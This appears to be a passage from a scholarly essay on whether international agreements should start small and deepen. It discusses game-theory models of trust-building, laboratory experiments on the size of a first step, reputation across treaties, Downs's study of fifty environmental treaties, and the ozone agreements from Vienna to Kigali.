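Now suppose the two states can first try an agreement at one tenth of the stakes, which brings a gain of 1 or a loss of 3. On its own this is also a bad bet, with an average loss of 1. But if exploiters cheat on the small agreement, the state learns whether its partner is trustworthy. Half the time it is, and the state goes on to the full agreement and gains 10. Otherwise the state stops. The second step is therefore worth 5 on average, and the two steps together are worth 4.

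The result is different if exploiters comply with the small agreement so that they can betray the large one. The first step then brings a certain gain of 1, but the state learns nothing from its partner's compliance, because both types of partner comply. The chance that the partner is trustworthy is still 0.5 and the full agreement still loses 10 on average, so the state should stop after the first step.

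An exploiter has good reason to wait. If betraying the full agreement would bring it 20, betraying a trial at one tenth of the stakes would bring 2. By keeping to the trial it gets 1 now and a chance of 20 later, so it should cheat at once only if it thinks there is less than a 5 per cent chance that the full agreement will follow. Such a trial will therefore expose an exploiter that is impatient or expects no second step, but probably not a patient one. To expose more exploiters, the trial has to be large enough that keeping to it means giving up something they badly want now. But the honest state will not accept a trial that is too large. In this example it would refuse one above half the full stakes, because its average loss on the trial would exceed the 5 it expects from the second step.

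### How large the first step should be

In 1962, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that the United States announce and carry out a series of small conciliatory acts, invite the Soviet Union to respond in kind, and take larger steps if it did. He called this strategy "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". Each step had to be small enough that the United States could still defend itself if the Soviet Union took advantage of it. This requirement limits how large the first step can be, and later theorists showed why it can also be too small.

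Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, finds that trustworthy states can reassure each other through gestures he calls costly signals if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present his model in a simple form. Two states meet twice, and each time they simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each knows whether it is trustworthy but not whether the other is. The payoffs in the second round are as follows.

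| What happens | Trustworthy state gets | Exploiter gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| It cheats and the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 0 | 0 |
| It cooperates and the other cheats | −1 | −1 |

The first round has the same payoffs multiplied by s, so s = 0.5 means half the stakes. The chance that the other state is trustworthy is t. The first round works as a test only if trustworthy states prefer to cooperate in it and exploiters prefer to cheat.

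An exploiter that cheats at once gets 2st on average, and nothing later because its partner now knows it is an exploiter. If it cooperates first, it gets st − s(1 − t) on average in the first round and can expect 2t from cheating in the second. Cheating at once is better if s is above 2t. This exploiter is easier to expose than the one in the earlier example because its partner may also be an exploiter and could cheat it while it pretends to be trustworthy.

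A trustworthy state gets 2st − s(1 − t) at first and 2t later if it cooperates, and st at first and nothing later if it cheats. If t is below one half, it prefers to cooperate as long as s is below 2t/(1 − 2t). The stakes of the first step should therefore be between two thirds and twice those of the second when the chance of a trustworthy partner is one in three, and between a fifth and a quarter of them when it is one in ten.

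Kydd concludes that states which want only security can always find a way to reassure each other, because some size of gesture will work however low the trust. Offensive realists disagree. They hold that states cannot know each other's intentions and must assume the worst, and they argue that any gesture will be either so safe that exploiters copy it or so risky that honest states refuse to make it. In the model, there is always a middle range, but it becomes very narrow when trust is low. A government that can only guess at its rival's payoffs could easily miss it.

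The lower limit also counts against the transformational strategy's soft initial obligations, which are too shallow for members to learn from them who would keep a demanding promise.

Other work extends the idea to more than two steps. In articles from 1999 and 2002, the economist Joel Watson studied partners who meet repeatedly and can leave at any time. He found conditions in which gradually raising the stakes helps them cooperate. Langlois and Langlois (2001) analysed international agreements that states carry out in phases, a common arrangement in trade, arms reduction and environmental policy. Phasing limits the damage from betrayal, because a state that catches its partner cheating can withhold its own next reduction.

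In a 2005 book, Kydd used costly reassurance to explain the end of the Cold War. Mikhail Gorbachev took a series of dramatic steps to disengage from Europe, often without waiting for the West to reciprocate. An expansionist leader would have avoided these steps, so they eventually persuaded even very suspicious observers. This may help explain why the arms treaties of 1987 to 1991 went so deep without formal penalties. But the theory does not explain why Soviet aims had changed. Gorbachev's steps only revealed that change to the West, and they were far from small.

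### What happened in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people at Purdue University in the United States, almost all undergraduates. In each game a computer paired two players at random and gave each the payoffs of a trustworthy state or an exploiter. Players knew their own type and the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The best result in the second round paid a dollar, and the first-round stakes ranged from one fifth of the second-round stakes to twice as much. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done and earned 50 cents if they correctly guessed the partner's type.

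Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first-round stakes were intermediate, as the theory predicts. At the lowest stakes, fewer than 60 per cent of the players who cooperated in the first round were trustworthy, so cooperation was weak evidence of trustworthiness. At the highest stakes the figure was nearly 85 per cent, but trustworthy players were much less willing to risk cooperating.

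Although a first step of the right size helped, players cooperated far less than the theory predicts. When the chance of a trustworthy partner was one third, 60 to 80 per cent of trustworthy pairs failed to reach mutual cooperation in the second round, even at intermediate stakes. The model predicts that all such pairs would succeed at some of those stakes.

Another series of experiments relied on participants' own inclinations to cooperate or cheat instead of assigning them a type. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) had pairs play a prisoner's dilemma twice and varied how a fixed total stake was divided between the two rounds. Pairs earned the most when about a third of the total was at stake in the first round and the rest in the second. Shifting money to the second round makes early cooperation less risky and increases the reward for winning the partner's trust. But shifting too much encourages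 cheats to cooperate at first and makes betrayal in the second round more tempting.

The experimenters had chosen those stakes, but governments have to choose their own. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building rational cooperation on their own*, therefore let 66 people at the University of Wisconsin decide how to divide the total. Forty-four of them played 20 games each, always with a new partner, and the other 22 played 40. Both players in a pair proposed a division, and the computer picked one. Whatever a player gave to the partner tripled in value, and the rest stayed the same.

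Many players learned to start small. In the shorter sessions, the share who favoured a smaller first round rose from 36 per cent in the first six games to 54 per cent in the last six. In the longer session, it rose from 45 to 64 per cent. These changes are statistically weak because there were so few players, but the average proposal also moved towards a smaller first round, and that trend was significant. The most profitable division was almost the same as in the earlier experiment.

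Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs who chose their own division earned about 10 per cent more than pairs in the earlier experiment, who had received a random one. Among pairs with a fairly even division, the difference was 19 per cent. Part of that difference may arise because people who propose a fairly even division are more cooperative anyway. Players also seemed to treat a partner's proposal as a clue to his or her intentions. If diplomats do the same, a government may reveal something about itself by the first step it proposes, before it has kept or broken any promise.

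In both of these designs, some players stood to gain by cheating. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *One Step at a Time*, studied the easier case, in which nobody gains by cheating and the only danger is that someone else will hold back. In July 2010 they put 256 people, mostly students, into groups of four at Renmin University in Beijing. In each of twelve periods, every player received 20 points and decided whether to contribute a fixed stake to a joint project. If all four contributed, each got back double the stake. If anyone held back, those who had contributed lost their stake. The players learned only whether all four had contributed.

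Ye and colleagues compared three paths, with 18 groups on each. All the groups faced the same high stake, usually 14 points, in the last six periods, but they reached it differently. In the final period, the share of groups in which everyone paid was

- 16.7 per cent if the stake had been high from the start,
- 33.3 per cent if it had stayed at 2 for six periods and then jumped,
- 61.1 per cent if it had risen by 2 points each period.

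The early periods mattered so much because groups rarely recovered from failure. After a failed period, fewer than 20 per cent of groups succeeded in the next one, while groups that had succeeded nearly always did so again if the stake stayed the same or rose slightly. A sudden jump in the stake caused many previously successful groups to fail. When it went from 2 to 14, the share of individuals who paid fell by only about 15 percentage points, but the share of successful groups fell by nearly 40, because a project failed if even one member did not pay. A treaty that depends on every member could fail in the same way if its duties increase sharply, even when most members are still willing.

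The evidence for starting low instead of high is strong, but it is weaker for a gradual rise over a sudden jump, where the difference over the last six periods fell just short of statistical significance at the usual level. Asher, Nikolov and Ye (2015) publicly registered the study five years after running the experiment, so the registration is not evidence that they settled on their hypotheses beforehand.

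The laboratory results suggest that the best size for a first step depends on the problem. In the Beijing experiment, starting with a stake of one seventh of the final level worked well because nobody could profit by pretending. Some players could profit that way in the Wisconsin and Purdue experiments. In the Wisconsin games, the best first round was about half as large as the second, and at Purdue very small first steps did poorly.

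### From students to governments

The players in these experiments were mostly students playing for small sums, with an average player in Beijing earning about three dollars. A government has more at stake and more advice, which could make it a better judge of its partner. It also has rivals at home who will blame it for trusting the wrong partner, which could make it more suspicious. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger.

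The fixed payoffs may be a bigger problem, because the sacrifice that compliance requires of a state can change. A state that honestly passed a test when restraint was easy may cheat when restraint becomes harder. At Purdue, each player also knew the exact odds of meeting a trustworthy partner, and the partner's type stayed the same throughout. A government has to estimate the odds, and an election or a coup can change its partner's intentions after the test.

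Players in all these experiments also learned immediately whether the first step had succeeded. A government may not learn this, as when the United States missed most of Japan's breaches of the Washington Naval Treaty. If an exploiter can cheat in secret, a first agreement may make its partners more confident when they should be more careful. The first step therefore has to include inspection, because the case for the second depends on what the inspectors find.

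Conditions in the Beijing experiment were also favorable because players did not know the later stakes, so they had little reason to behave well early in order to cheat later. By contrast, states that sign a framework convention usually know that others hope to add stricter protocols, so an exploiter among them can plan to comply until the duties become important.

Governments have some advantages over the players in these experiments. They can negotiate for years and exclude a partner they distrust, whereas the Beijing players could not talk to one another and none of the players could choose their partners. Andreoni and colleagues also cite field evidence, from a 2003 article by Rauch and Watson, that starting small helps firms to build commercial relationships in developing countries. Firms resemble states more than students do, because firms choose their partners and set their own stakes.

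Yoder and Haynes think laboratory tests are better at ruling out theories than at proving that they work in the outside world. They chose conditions to favour cooperation, but low trust still prevented much of it. Rival governments have worse information, so they are unlikely to find reassurance easier.

### Whether a good reputation carries over

A first agreement can test a partner for a second only if the partner's behaviour in the first helps predict its behaviour in the second. Many scholars make the stronger assumption that a state has a single reputation, which any broken promise will damage across all its agreements. The idea is attractive because, as the legal scholar Brewster explains, a strong enough concern for reputation would make even self-interested states comply where reciprocity and retaliation are too weak.

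Downs and Jones (2002) argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that all but the newest states have several reputations. The United States had a reputation among United Nations officials for being behind on its dues and among NATO officials for paying its bills. Each group knew about the other record but had little reason to care. NATO members also acted together against Slobodan Milosevic's Yugoslavia while quarrelling over the banana trade.

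Downs and Jones argue that a broken promise should lower expectations about another agreement only if the burdens of keeping the two agreements rise and fall for similar reasons, and the state values the other agreement no more than the one it broke. When Haitian security forces turned away American troops trying to land for a United Nations mission, an American policy maker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones think German officials had no reason to doubt the American commitment to Germany, because the United States plainly valued it far more than the Haitian mission.

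States sometimes punish a violation in one field by retaliating in another, but this doesn't show that reputations carry over from one field to the other. A state that blocks a trade deal over human rights is usually trying to force a change in policy. It can do this without believing that a government that mistreats prisoners will also break its promises on tariffs.

This objection applies to good conduct as well as bad. A state that neglects a minor treaty might still keep an important one, so a trivial first agreement could make a reliable partner look unreliable. A state that keeps an easy promise may also break a harder one. If two agreements are equally hard to keep, compliance with the less valuable one is encouraging, because the state has even more reason to keep the other. But a deeper agreement is usually harder to keep, and then this inference fails.

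In the Beijing experiment, players carried trust from one group to another only briefly. After twelve periods, Ye and colleagues reshuffled the players into new groups. In the first period after the reshuffle, 86.1 per cent of the players from the gradual groups paid the stake, compared with 73.9 per cent of the others. The difference had largely disappeared by the next period, once players had seen how their new groups behaved. The experiment measured trust in strangers, not in partners with a known reputation, but it suggests that good experience with one group is a poor substitute for experience with the next.

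In one reply, the law review article *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that a violation can lead other states to see the violator as a security threat, as well as to exclude it from later treaties. A breach could therefore have consequences in unrelated fields. This argument is less useful to defenders of starting small, because they need good behaviour to carry over as well.

Downs and Jones themselves expect states to test a new state or government in agreements of modest importance before risking more. They think this has little effect on overall compliance, because few states are new at any time and each soon acquires separate reputations in different fields. A better reply to them is that separate reputations are much less of a problem when an agreement deepens within a single field. If two states destroy ten missiles of one type under inspection and then negotiate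 over a hundred more, both rounds hurt the same military interests, so good conduct in the first is useful evidence of how each state will behave in the second.

The reply is weaker when the first step requires a different kind of effort from the second. Governments that only attended meetings under the 1979 air pollution convention had not yet shown that they would make their power companies cut emissions.

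## Fifty environmental agreements: broad and shallow against small and deep

Laboratory games can show why a small first step might work, but their players never had to write a treaty or decide who could join. Downs and two colleagues examined fifty real environmental agreements. Downs reported the results in his 1998 article and published a fuller critique of the transformational strategy with Danish and Barsoom in 2000.

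Managerial writers point out that treaty bodies hardly ever punish anyone. Downs replies that this fits both theories, because nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Counting the disputes that states settle quietly doesn't show which theory is right either. States may settle because they know the case will otherwise go to a formal hearing, and the disputes they settle may be the least serious ones. Downs and his colleagues therefore looked at what governments had chosen to write into their treaties.

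### What governments wrote down

The fifty treaties were all the multilateral agreements in a United Nations environmental register that were in force and that the United States had signed. Their provisions on enforcement fell into three groups:

- 35 had none, or mentioned only non-binding arbitration.
- 5 allowed a response such as "appropriate action", which was too vague to classify.
- 10 named a specific sanction, a procedure for imposing one, fines, or enforcement through domestic law.

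Downs accepts that most agreements need little enforcement, but he argues that deeper treaties tend to have stronger enforcement. He and his colleagues scored each treaty on its depth and the strength of its enforcement, and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two scores. This means that differences in one score statistically account for a little over half of the differences in the other.

This is a strong relationship, but the theory concerns what a treaty requires, whereas the researchers scored depth by how much behaviour had changed since the treaty was signed, using published accounts of its effects. A demanding treaty that everyone ignored would therefore count as shallow. The correlation could mean that governments attach penalties to demanding treaties, as Downs believes. It could also mean that penalties make treaties work, or that governments which already intend to change don't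 mind accepting penalties, in which case enforcement would play no role.

A cleaner test would compare deep treaties that differed only in whether they had enforcement. Downs explains that too few such pairs exist to study, because governments usually add enforcement to their deep agreements. He concedes that governments might be wrong to think they need it.

### Coal and steel without Britain

The transformational strategy relies on discussion, but Downs points out that discussion often leads nowhere, citing the talks between China and Taiwan, between the two Koreas, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. Talking does little harm in itself, but if willing states put off a serious agreement until the others are ready, they lose whatever they could have achieved on their own in the meantime.

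The sequential strategy is meant to avoid that problem by letting willing states go ahead with a demanding, enforced agreement. A reluctant state might join later if, for example, a cleaner technology becomes cheap or its exporters become more powerful at home. According to Downs, starting small is better if the deep agreement will gain members faster than a broad one would gain depth, but worse if the states left out resent an institution they had no part in designing and refuse to join.

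Downs's main example is European integration. In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which put their coal and steel industries under a common authority with the power to bind governments. Britain stayed out. Downs asks what would have happened if France and Germany had instead made an agreement weak enough for Britain to accept and waited for discussion to change Britain's mind. He suspects integration would have been much slower.

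The six founded the European Economic Community in 1957. Britain joined in 1973, and the European Union now has 27 members. Downs cites the political scientists Burley and Mattli, who point out that when members deepened their cooperation in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, they also strengthened the European Court of Justice's power to monitor and punish violations. Much of this enforcement happens within the member states, because Community law became part of their domestic law.

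The Coal and Steel Community was demanding from the start, so it is not evidence of whether shallow agreements deepen. It does show that a small, deep agreement can attract states that initially refused to join. British governments came to want membership while outside, without years of persuasion in a weaker joint body. But joining did not permanently settle Britain's preferences. It remained a reluctant member, kept its own currency and left the Union in 2020.

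France also had an unusually urgent reason to begin, because it had just fought a war with Germany and wanted some control over the industries that could supply another. The sequential strategy needs a group of similarly willing states, but it doesn't include a way to create one.

### Fourteen treaties against seven

Downs and his colleagues then used the fifty treaties to compare the two strategies. Fourteen had all the features of the transformational strategy when states signed them. Seven began with a limited membership and much stronger enforcement. The other 29 belonged to neither group.

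The median sequential treaty scored 53 per cent higher on the depth scale than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational treaties seemed to have achieved nothing. The difference in depth remained significant after the researchers allowed for group size, which matters because a group of similar countries, such as the Scandinavian states, can often agree on more than a large and varied one. The sequential treaties had also increased their membership by an average of 308 per cent, to about four times the original number.

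If these results are right, strong enforcement did not prevent treaties from growing, and many broad, soft treaties did not deepen much. But the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Downs calls the depth scale crude, and "53 per cent deeper" has a clear meaning only if each step on the scale represents the same amount of change, so the order of the two medians is more informative than the distance between them.

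The membership figure is an average of only seven cases, so a single treaty could account for much of it. The average would be 308 per cent if one treaty had grown by 1,500 per cent and the other six had only slightly more than doubled. A treaty that starts small also has more room to grow than one that almost every state has already joined.

The researchers also used conditions on the day of signing as their counterfactual, so they credited treaties with improvements that would have happened anyway. Elsewhere in the article, Downs argues that governments change their policies mainly because of new technology, prices and rising incomes, yet his depth scores count the effects of all these forces as effects of the treaty. That would favour the sequential group if its founders were mostly rich countries that were already becoming cleaner.

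The same method can also make a useful treaty look worthless. Suppose pollution would have doubled without a treaty but stayed level with one. Pollution is the same as on the day of signing, so the treaty scores zero. Some of the transformational treaties that seemed to have achieved nothing may have kept a problem from getting worse. Even experts who study a treaty closely often disagree about what it has achieved. *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes* (Young, 2011) found substantial differences of opinion after three decades of intense research.

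The biggest difficulty is that governments choose a treaty's design to suit the problem. A few neighbours with similar incomes and a shared river can easily write and enforce strict rules. Governments may choose a broad, soft treaty because the problem involves many states, several of which don't want to act. The neighbours would probably achieve more than the larger group even if the two had swapped designs. Allowing for the number of members removes only part of this difference, since five states can disagree as sharply as fifty. Downs and colleagues' 1996 warning against judging orchestras without considering the difficulty of the music applies here too.

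Downs himself asks readers to treat the data as a small first step and with "a healthy dose of skepticism". The data are still useful against the strongest transformational claims. A few growing, well-enforced treaties are enough to disprove the idea that enforcement always keeps states away. If even a few of the fourteen achieved nothing, joining and deliberating do not reliably lead to deeper cooperation. The data give much weaker support for telling governments to start small.

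### Whether a deeper agreement has to be smaller

The case for starting small assumes that reluctant members make an agreement shallower. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) derives this effect from a model in which members vote on one policy that applies to all of them.

In a hypothetical example, eleven states share a sea. Without an agreement, the cleanest would discharge 10 tons of waste a year, the next 20, and so on up to 110. If all eleven vote by simple majority on a common limit, the state in the middle decides, and the limit is 60 tons. If only the five cleanest states form an agreement, the same rule gives a limit of 30. If all eleven have to agree, the dirtiest can hold out for 110, which changes nothing. Critics fear that the transformational strategy will lead to this last result.

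But a looser limit that all eleven states obeyed would leave the sea cleaner. Without a treaty, the eleven discharge 660 tons. If they all obeyed a limit of 60, the total would fall to 510. The five-state treaty would reduce it only to 630, because the dirtiest states would be outside it and its cleanest members already discharge less than its limit. The five-state treaty is also the shallower of the two when measured against what its members would have done anyway, since its strict limit cuts only 30 tons from the five of them together.

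States that lose the vote on a broad treaty can refuse to sign it, so Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replaces voting with bargaining. One state proposes a treaty, and bargaining continues unless every invited state accepts. The proposal can set a different limit for each member, but every member must be willing to sign and comply. If a member cheats, the others temporarily return to their old policies.

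In one of Gilligan's examples, four states would each emit one unit of pollution without a treaty, and a more reluctant fifth state would emit two. The table shows the results of a treaty that excludes the fifth state and of one that includes it.

| | State that proposes | Each of three others | Reluctant state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Treaty without the reluctant state | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 3.47 |
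| Treaty with all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

The reluctant state cuts its pollution by a smaller share than the others, but three of them cut more than they would without it. The others gain a great deal when the largest polluter reduces its emissions, so they accept stricter limits in return. The proposer takes a little of the benefit by polluting slightly more. The larger agreement is therefore deeper overall, and limiting membership would have made things worse.

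This result assumes that a refusal from any invited state stops the whole treaty, which Gilligan acknowledges as a limitation. The reluctant state joins only for that reason, since it would be better off outside, enjoying the others' cuts without making its own. Real treaties usually take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them, so a reluctant state may hope to stay out while the others go ahead. Gilligan has shown that including such a state need not weaken everyone else's duties, but not how to get it to join.

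Gilligan's model nonetheless explains why some institutions began with a broad membership. The GATT's 23 founders made up about 60 per cent of the world's market economies in 1947, and he finds no sign that they excluded protectionist states to keep the agreement deep. India, an early member, was among the most protectionist states in the world. A trade-off between breadth and depth is more plausible when every member must adopt the same policy, as with Europe's single currency. The same is true of a complete ban on a weapon, because different limits for willing and reluctant states would defeat its purpose.

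### Which parts of a treaty keep states away

In *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013) examined how different treaty features affected membership in more than 200 global environmental treaties. Fewer states joined treaties with specific obligations, but monitoring and enforcement provisions did not reduce membership. Treaties that offered assistance attracted substantially more members, and procedures for settling disputes also increased membership. They conclude that policymakers do not necessarily have to water down a global treaty to get more states to join.

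These findings support only part of the transformational strategy, which recommends beginning with soft duties and avoiding enforcement. Beginning with soft duties does seem to bring in more members, but avoiding enforcement looks unnecessary for that purpose, which is consistent with the growth of Downs's sequential treaties. The success of assistance also supports the managerial school, although Downs warns that a state may worry less about breaking a rule if it expects a violation to bring more aid.

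However, the study measures the wording of treaties, and a precisely worded duty can still require very little. A penalty for breaking an easy rule will deter few governments from joining, so the lack of an effect among existing treaties doesn't prove that states would accept the same penalty in a demanding one. Negotiators may also have dropped enforcement clauses that they expected to drive states away.

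Enforcement could do harm even if it doesn't discourage states from joining. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, cite studies of contracts between individuals in which the threat of outside sanctions seemed to displace the parties' own willingness to keep their word. They suggest that too much outside enforcement could do the same to international agreements. Governments differ from individuals in many ways, but this is a more serious worry for the sequential strategy than losing members, because its treaties rely on strong enforcement from the beginning.

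Another drawback may appear only as an agreement grows. In *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce and Eldredge argue that the GATT and the WTO did less to promote trade between their members as membership increased. They test this with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from features such as the size of their economies and the distance between them. In an earlier presentation of the research, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge blamed consensus decision-making, which limited how much the members could agree to.

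If they are right, a broad start may do no harm while later expansion does. The kind of countries that join later could also be part of the explanation. Gilligan notes that many former colonies of GATT members joined with little more than a formality, and an agreement may have less effect on trade between such countries even if the older members are unaffected by their joining. Founders who follow the sequential strategy should settle the voting rules before expanding. If each new member receives a veto, the founders may lose the freedom to deepen the agreement that they gained by starting without those countries.

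Some recent theory also favours starting broadly. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models states that build up a shared good over time, such as protection against climate change. It compares narrow, deep, long-lasting agreements with broad, shallow, shorter ones. In this model, the broad, shallow ones leave at least some countries better off and none worse off. A shallow agreement could therefore be the better choice even if it never deepened, a possibility missing from both strategies. But this result has yet to pass the kind of test that Downs attempted with real treaties.

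### When outsiders can undo the benefit

Downs recommends starting small only when the founding members can gain something substantial from their agreement while other states remain outside. A few states can clean up a lake that only they use, but they cannot protect a shared fish stock if a large foreign fleet keeps fishing it. Enforcement is also harder for the fish stock, because members cannot deny a violator its share of the benefit, and each has less reason to punish violations as membership grows.

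An agreement can also leave out the states whose behaviour it needs to change. Downs gives the examples of European states agreeing to outlaw female circumcision and developing countries banning research on missile defence. The members of either treaty could comply perfectly and accomplish almost nothing. He thinks the 1997 landmine treaty was different, because many of the states ready to sign it had mines in their own soil. Where the reluctant states are essential, he suggests either including everyone or leaving out at most a handful of the most difficult states.

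Even a few holdouts can matter a great deal in security. Downs uses the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, as an example of states going ahead without holdouts such as India and China. China joined in 1992, but India and its rival Pakistan never did. Both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, a few months after his article appeared. By then nearly every other state had joined, so going ahead had brought wide restraint elsewhere, but the treaty did not bind the two rivals in South Asia.

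## Ozone: from a convention without limits to a phase-out

Defenders of starting with shallow agreements most often cite the treaties that protect the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985, governments agreed only to study damage to the layer and keep talking. Five years later, they agreed to stop producing the chemicals that caused most of the damage, and production has since almost ended.

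Those chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and foam. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. A country that gives up CFCs pays the full cost but shares the benefit with everyone else, so the problem looked like a prisoner's dilemma.

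### What each agreement required

By the early 1980s, the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had banned most CFC sprays. In the talks that led to the Vienna Convention, they proposed that everyone else do the same. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it had already adopted and its factories could easily meet. The two sides failed to agree, so the convention contains no limits. It commits its members to cooperate in research, monitoring and the exchange of information. The governments also resolved to keep negotiating towards a protocol, which they hoped to adopt in 1987.

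The table gives the main duties of developed countries at each step. Developing countries had more time, initially a delay of ten years.

| Agreement | Main duties | What had changed shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, March 1985 | Research and monitoring, no limits | Several countries had banned CFC sprays |
| Montreal, September 1987 | Hold CFC use at its 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Scientists had found the ozone hole, DuPont had accepted international limits, and American regulators faced a legal deadline |
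| London, June 1990 | Cut CFCs by 50% by 1995, 85% by 1997 and 100% by 2000 | Scientists had linked the hole to chlorine, and DuPont had promised to stop making CFCs |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 and their first replacements, HCFCs, by 2030 | NASA had measured high levels of ozone-destroying chlorine over the north, and substitutes were on sale |
| Kigali, October 2016 | Cut HFCs, a later group of replacements, by 85% by 2036 | Firms had developed refrigerants that warm the climate far less, and the EU and United States had restricted HFCs |

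The Kigali Amendment deals with a problem that the earlier agreements helped create. Manufacturers replaced the chemicals that the protocol was phasing out with HFCs, which do not damage the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an official estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### Why governments and firms moved

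In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Their records went back to 1957, so the discovery did not depend on the convention. The report caused alarm, but scientists had not established the cause when governments met in Montreal. Negotiators relied mainly on the older theory that CFCs would slowly thin the ozone layer worldwide. Aircraft measurements soon linked the Antarctic hole to chlorine, and in March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA reported losses over the northern hemisphere as well.

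American law put separate pressure on producers. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to regulate CFCs, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to do so. American firms therefore faced possible limits at home that their foreign competitors would escape, which gave them a reason to prefer an international agreement. Members of Congress also proposed restricting imports from countries without similar controls.

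DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had looked for substitutes in the 1970s but largely stopped around 1980, when regulation seemed less likely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, and that September it accepted the idea of international limits. In March 1988, days after the NASA panel reported, it announced it would stop making CFCs.

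One explanation is that DuPont expected to earn more from new, patented chemicals than from CFCs, which many firms could make. Another is that the science had become too strong to dispute, and that CFCs, at about 2 per cent of the company's sales, were not worth the damage to its reputation. Both may be right. DuPont did not yet have CFC substitutes for use in refrigerators and air conditioners on sale when governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so cheap substitutes cannot simply have caused the agreement. Companies developed the substitutes partly because they expected limits.

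Cheap alternatives to CFCs in sprays already existed, so European countries that had not banned CFC sprays could make much of the 50 per cent cut at little cost.

### Trade restrictions and the Multilateral Fund

From 1990, the protocol banned members from importing CFCs from non-members. It also provided for a ban on importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, and for limits on exports to non-members. These rules kept CFC producers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members, and they made it costly for countries to stay outside the protocol. Members had good reason to apply the rules because their own firms would otherwise lose business to unregulated competitors.

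Invented numbers show how the restrictions changed the decision to join. Suppose replacing CFCs costs a country 10, and the improvement in the ozone layer from its own cuts is worth only 2 to it. It loses 8 by joining, however many others have joined. Now suppose it would lose 20 in trade if all its export markets were members and it stayed outside, and proportionately less if only some were. If m is the share of those markets that have joined, the country should join when

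2 + 20m > 10

or once m is above 0.4. The restrictions have turned a prisoner's dilemma into something close to an assurance game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do. If a fund pays 6 of the 10, the country should join once m is above 0.1, so far fewer countries have to go first.

Governments created such a fund, the Multilateral Fund, in London in 1990. It pays developing countries the extra cost of meeting their obligations. Governments promised $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if China and India joined. WMO's *Expanding the Watch* explains that the fund works through United Nations agencies, the World Bank and individual donor governments.

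China and India had refused to join without financial help. Both had large home markets and could make their own CFCs, so losing access to foreign markets worried them less than it would a small exporter. With trade restrictions alone, they might have stayed out and supplied other non-members. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. South Korea, which depended heavily on manufactured exports, also joined in 1992. Taiwan could not become a member but adopted the controls anyway, because the protocol allowed members to lift the trade restrictions for non-members that met its terms. Taiwan received neither membership nor money from the fund, so its decision is good evidence that the restrictions mattered.

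Both measures also gave members something to withhold from a government that broke the rules. In 1995, Russia told the other members that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFCs. They tied financial help to its progress and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Donors later paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production by the end of 2000. This response closely resembled the managerial remedy for incapacity, but it included a trade penalty.

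### How deep was the Montreal Protocol?

The economists Scott Barrett, in 1994, and James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, in 1997, argued that the first cuts may have added little to what governments would have done anyway.

Barrett studied agreements that enforce themselves, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his model, such an agreement attracts many countries only if cooperation achieves little more for them than acting separately would. If cooperation would achieve much more, countries gain too much by staying out and benefiting from the members' cuts without making their own. If the model is right, the protocol's wide membership suggests that it required little of its members.

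The EPA's figures for the United States support him. In 1988, the agency estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring long-term benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States made the cuts alone, the cost would be the same and the benefits would still be about $1.4 trillion. Even if the agency had overstated the benefits tenfold, the United States would have gained by acting alone.

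Murdoch and Sandler compared CFC emissions in 61 countries in 1986 and 1989. Many countries had already cut their emissions substantially, although the protocol's first limit, a freeze, took effect only in mid-1989. The differences between countries resembled what the economists would expect if each country had acted on its own, according to its income and interests. They suggested that the protocol may have been largely symbolic.

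Their dates weaken this conclusion. Governments negotiated and signed the protocol between 1986 and 1989, so firms that cut back before the freeze may have been preparing for it. But they may also have been preparing for national laws, and their emissions would be the same either way.

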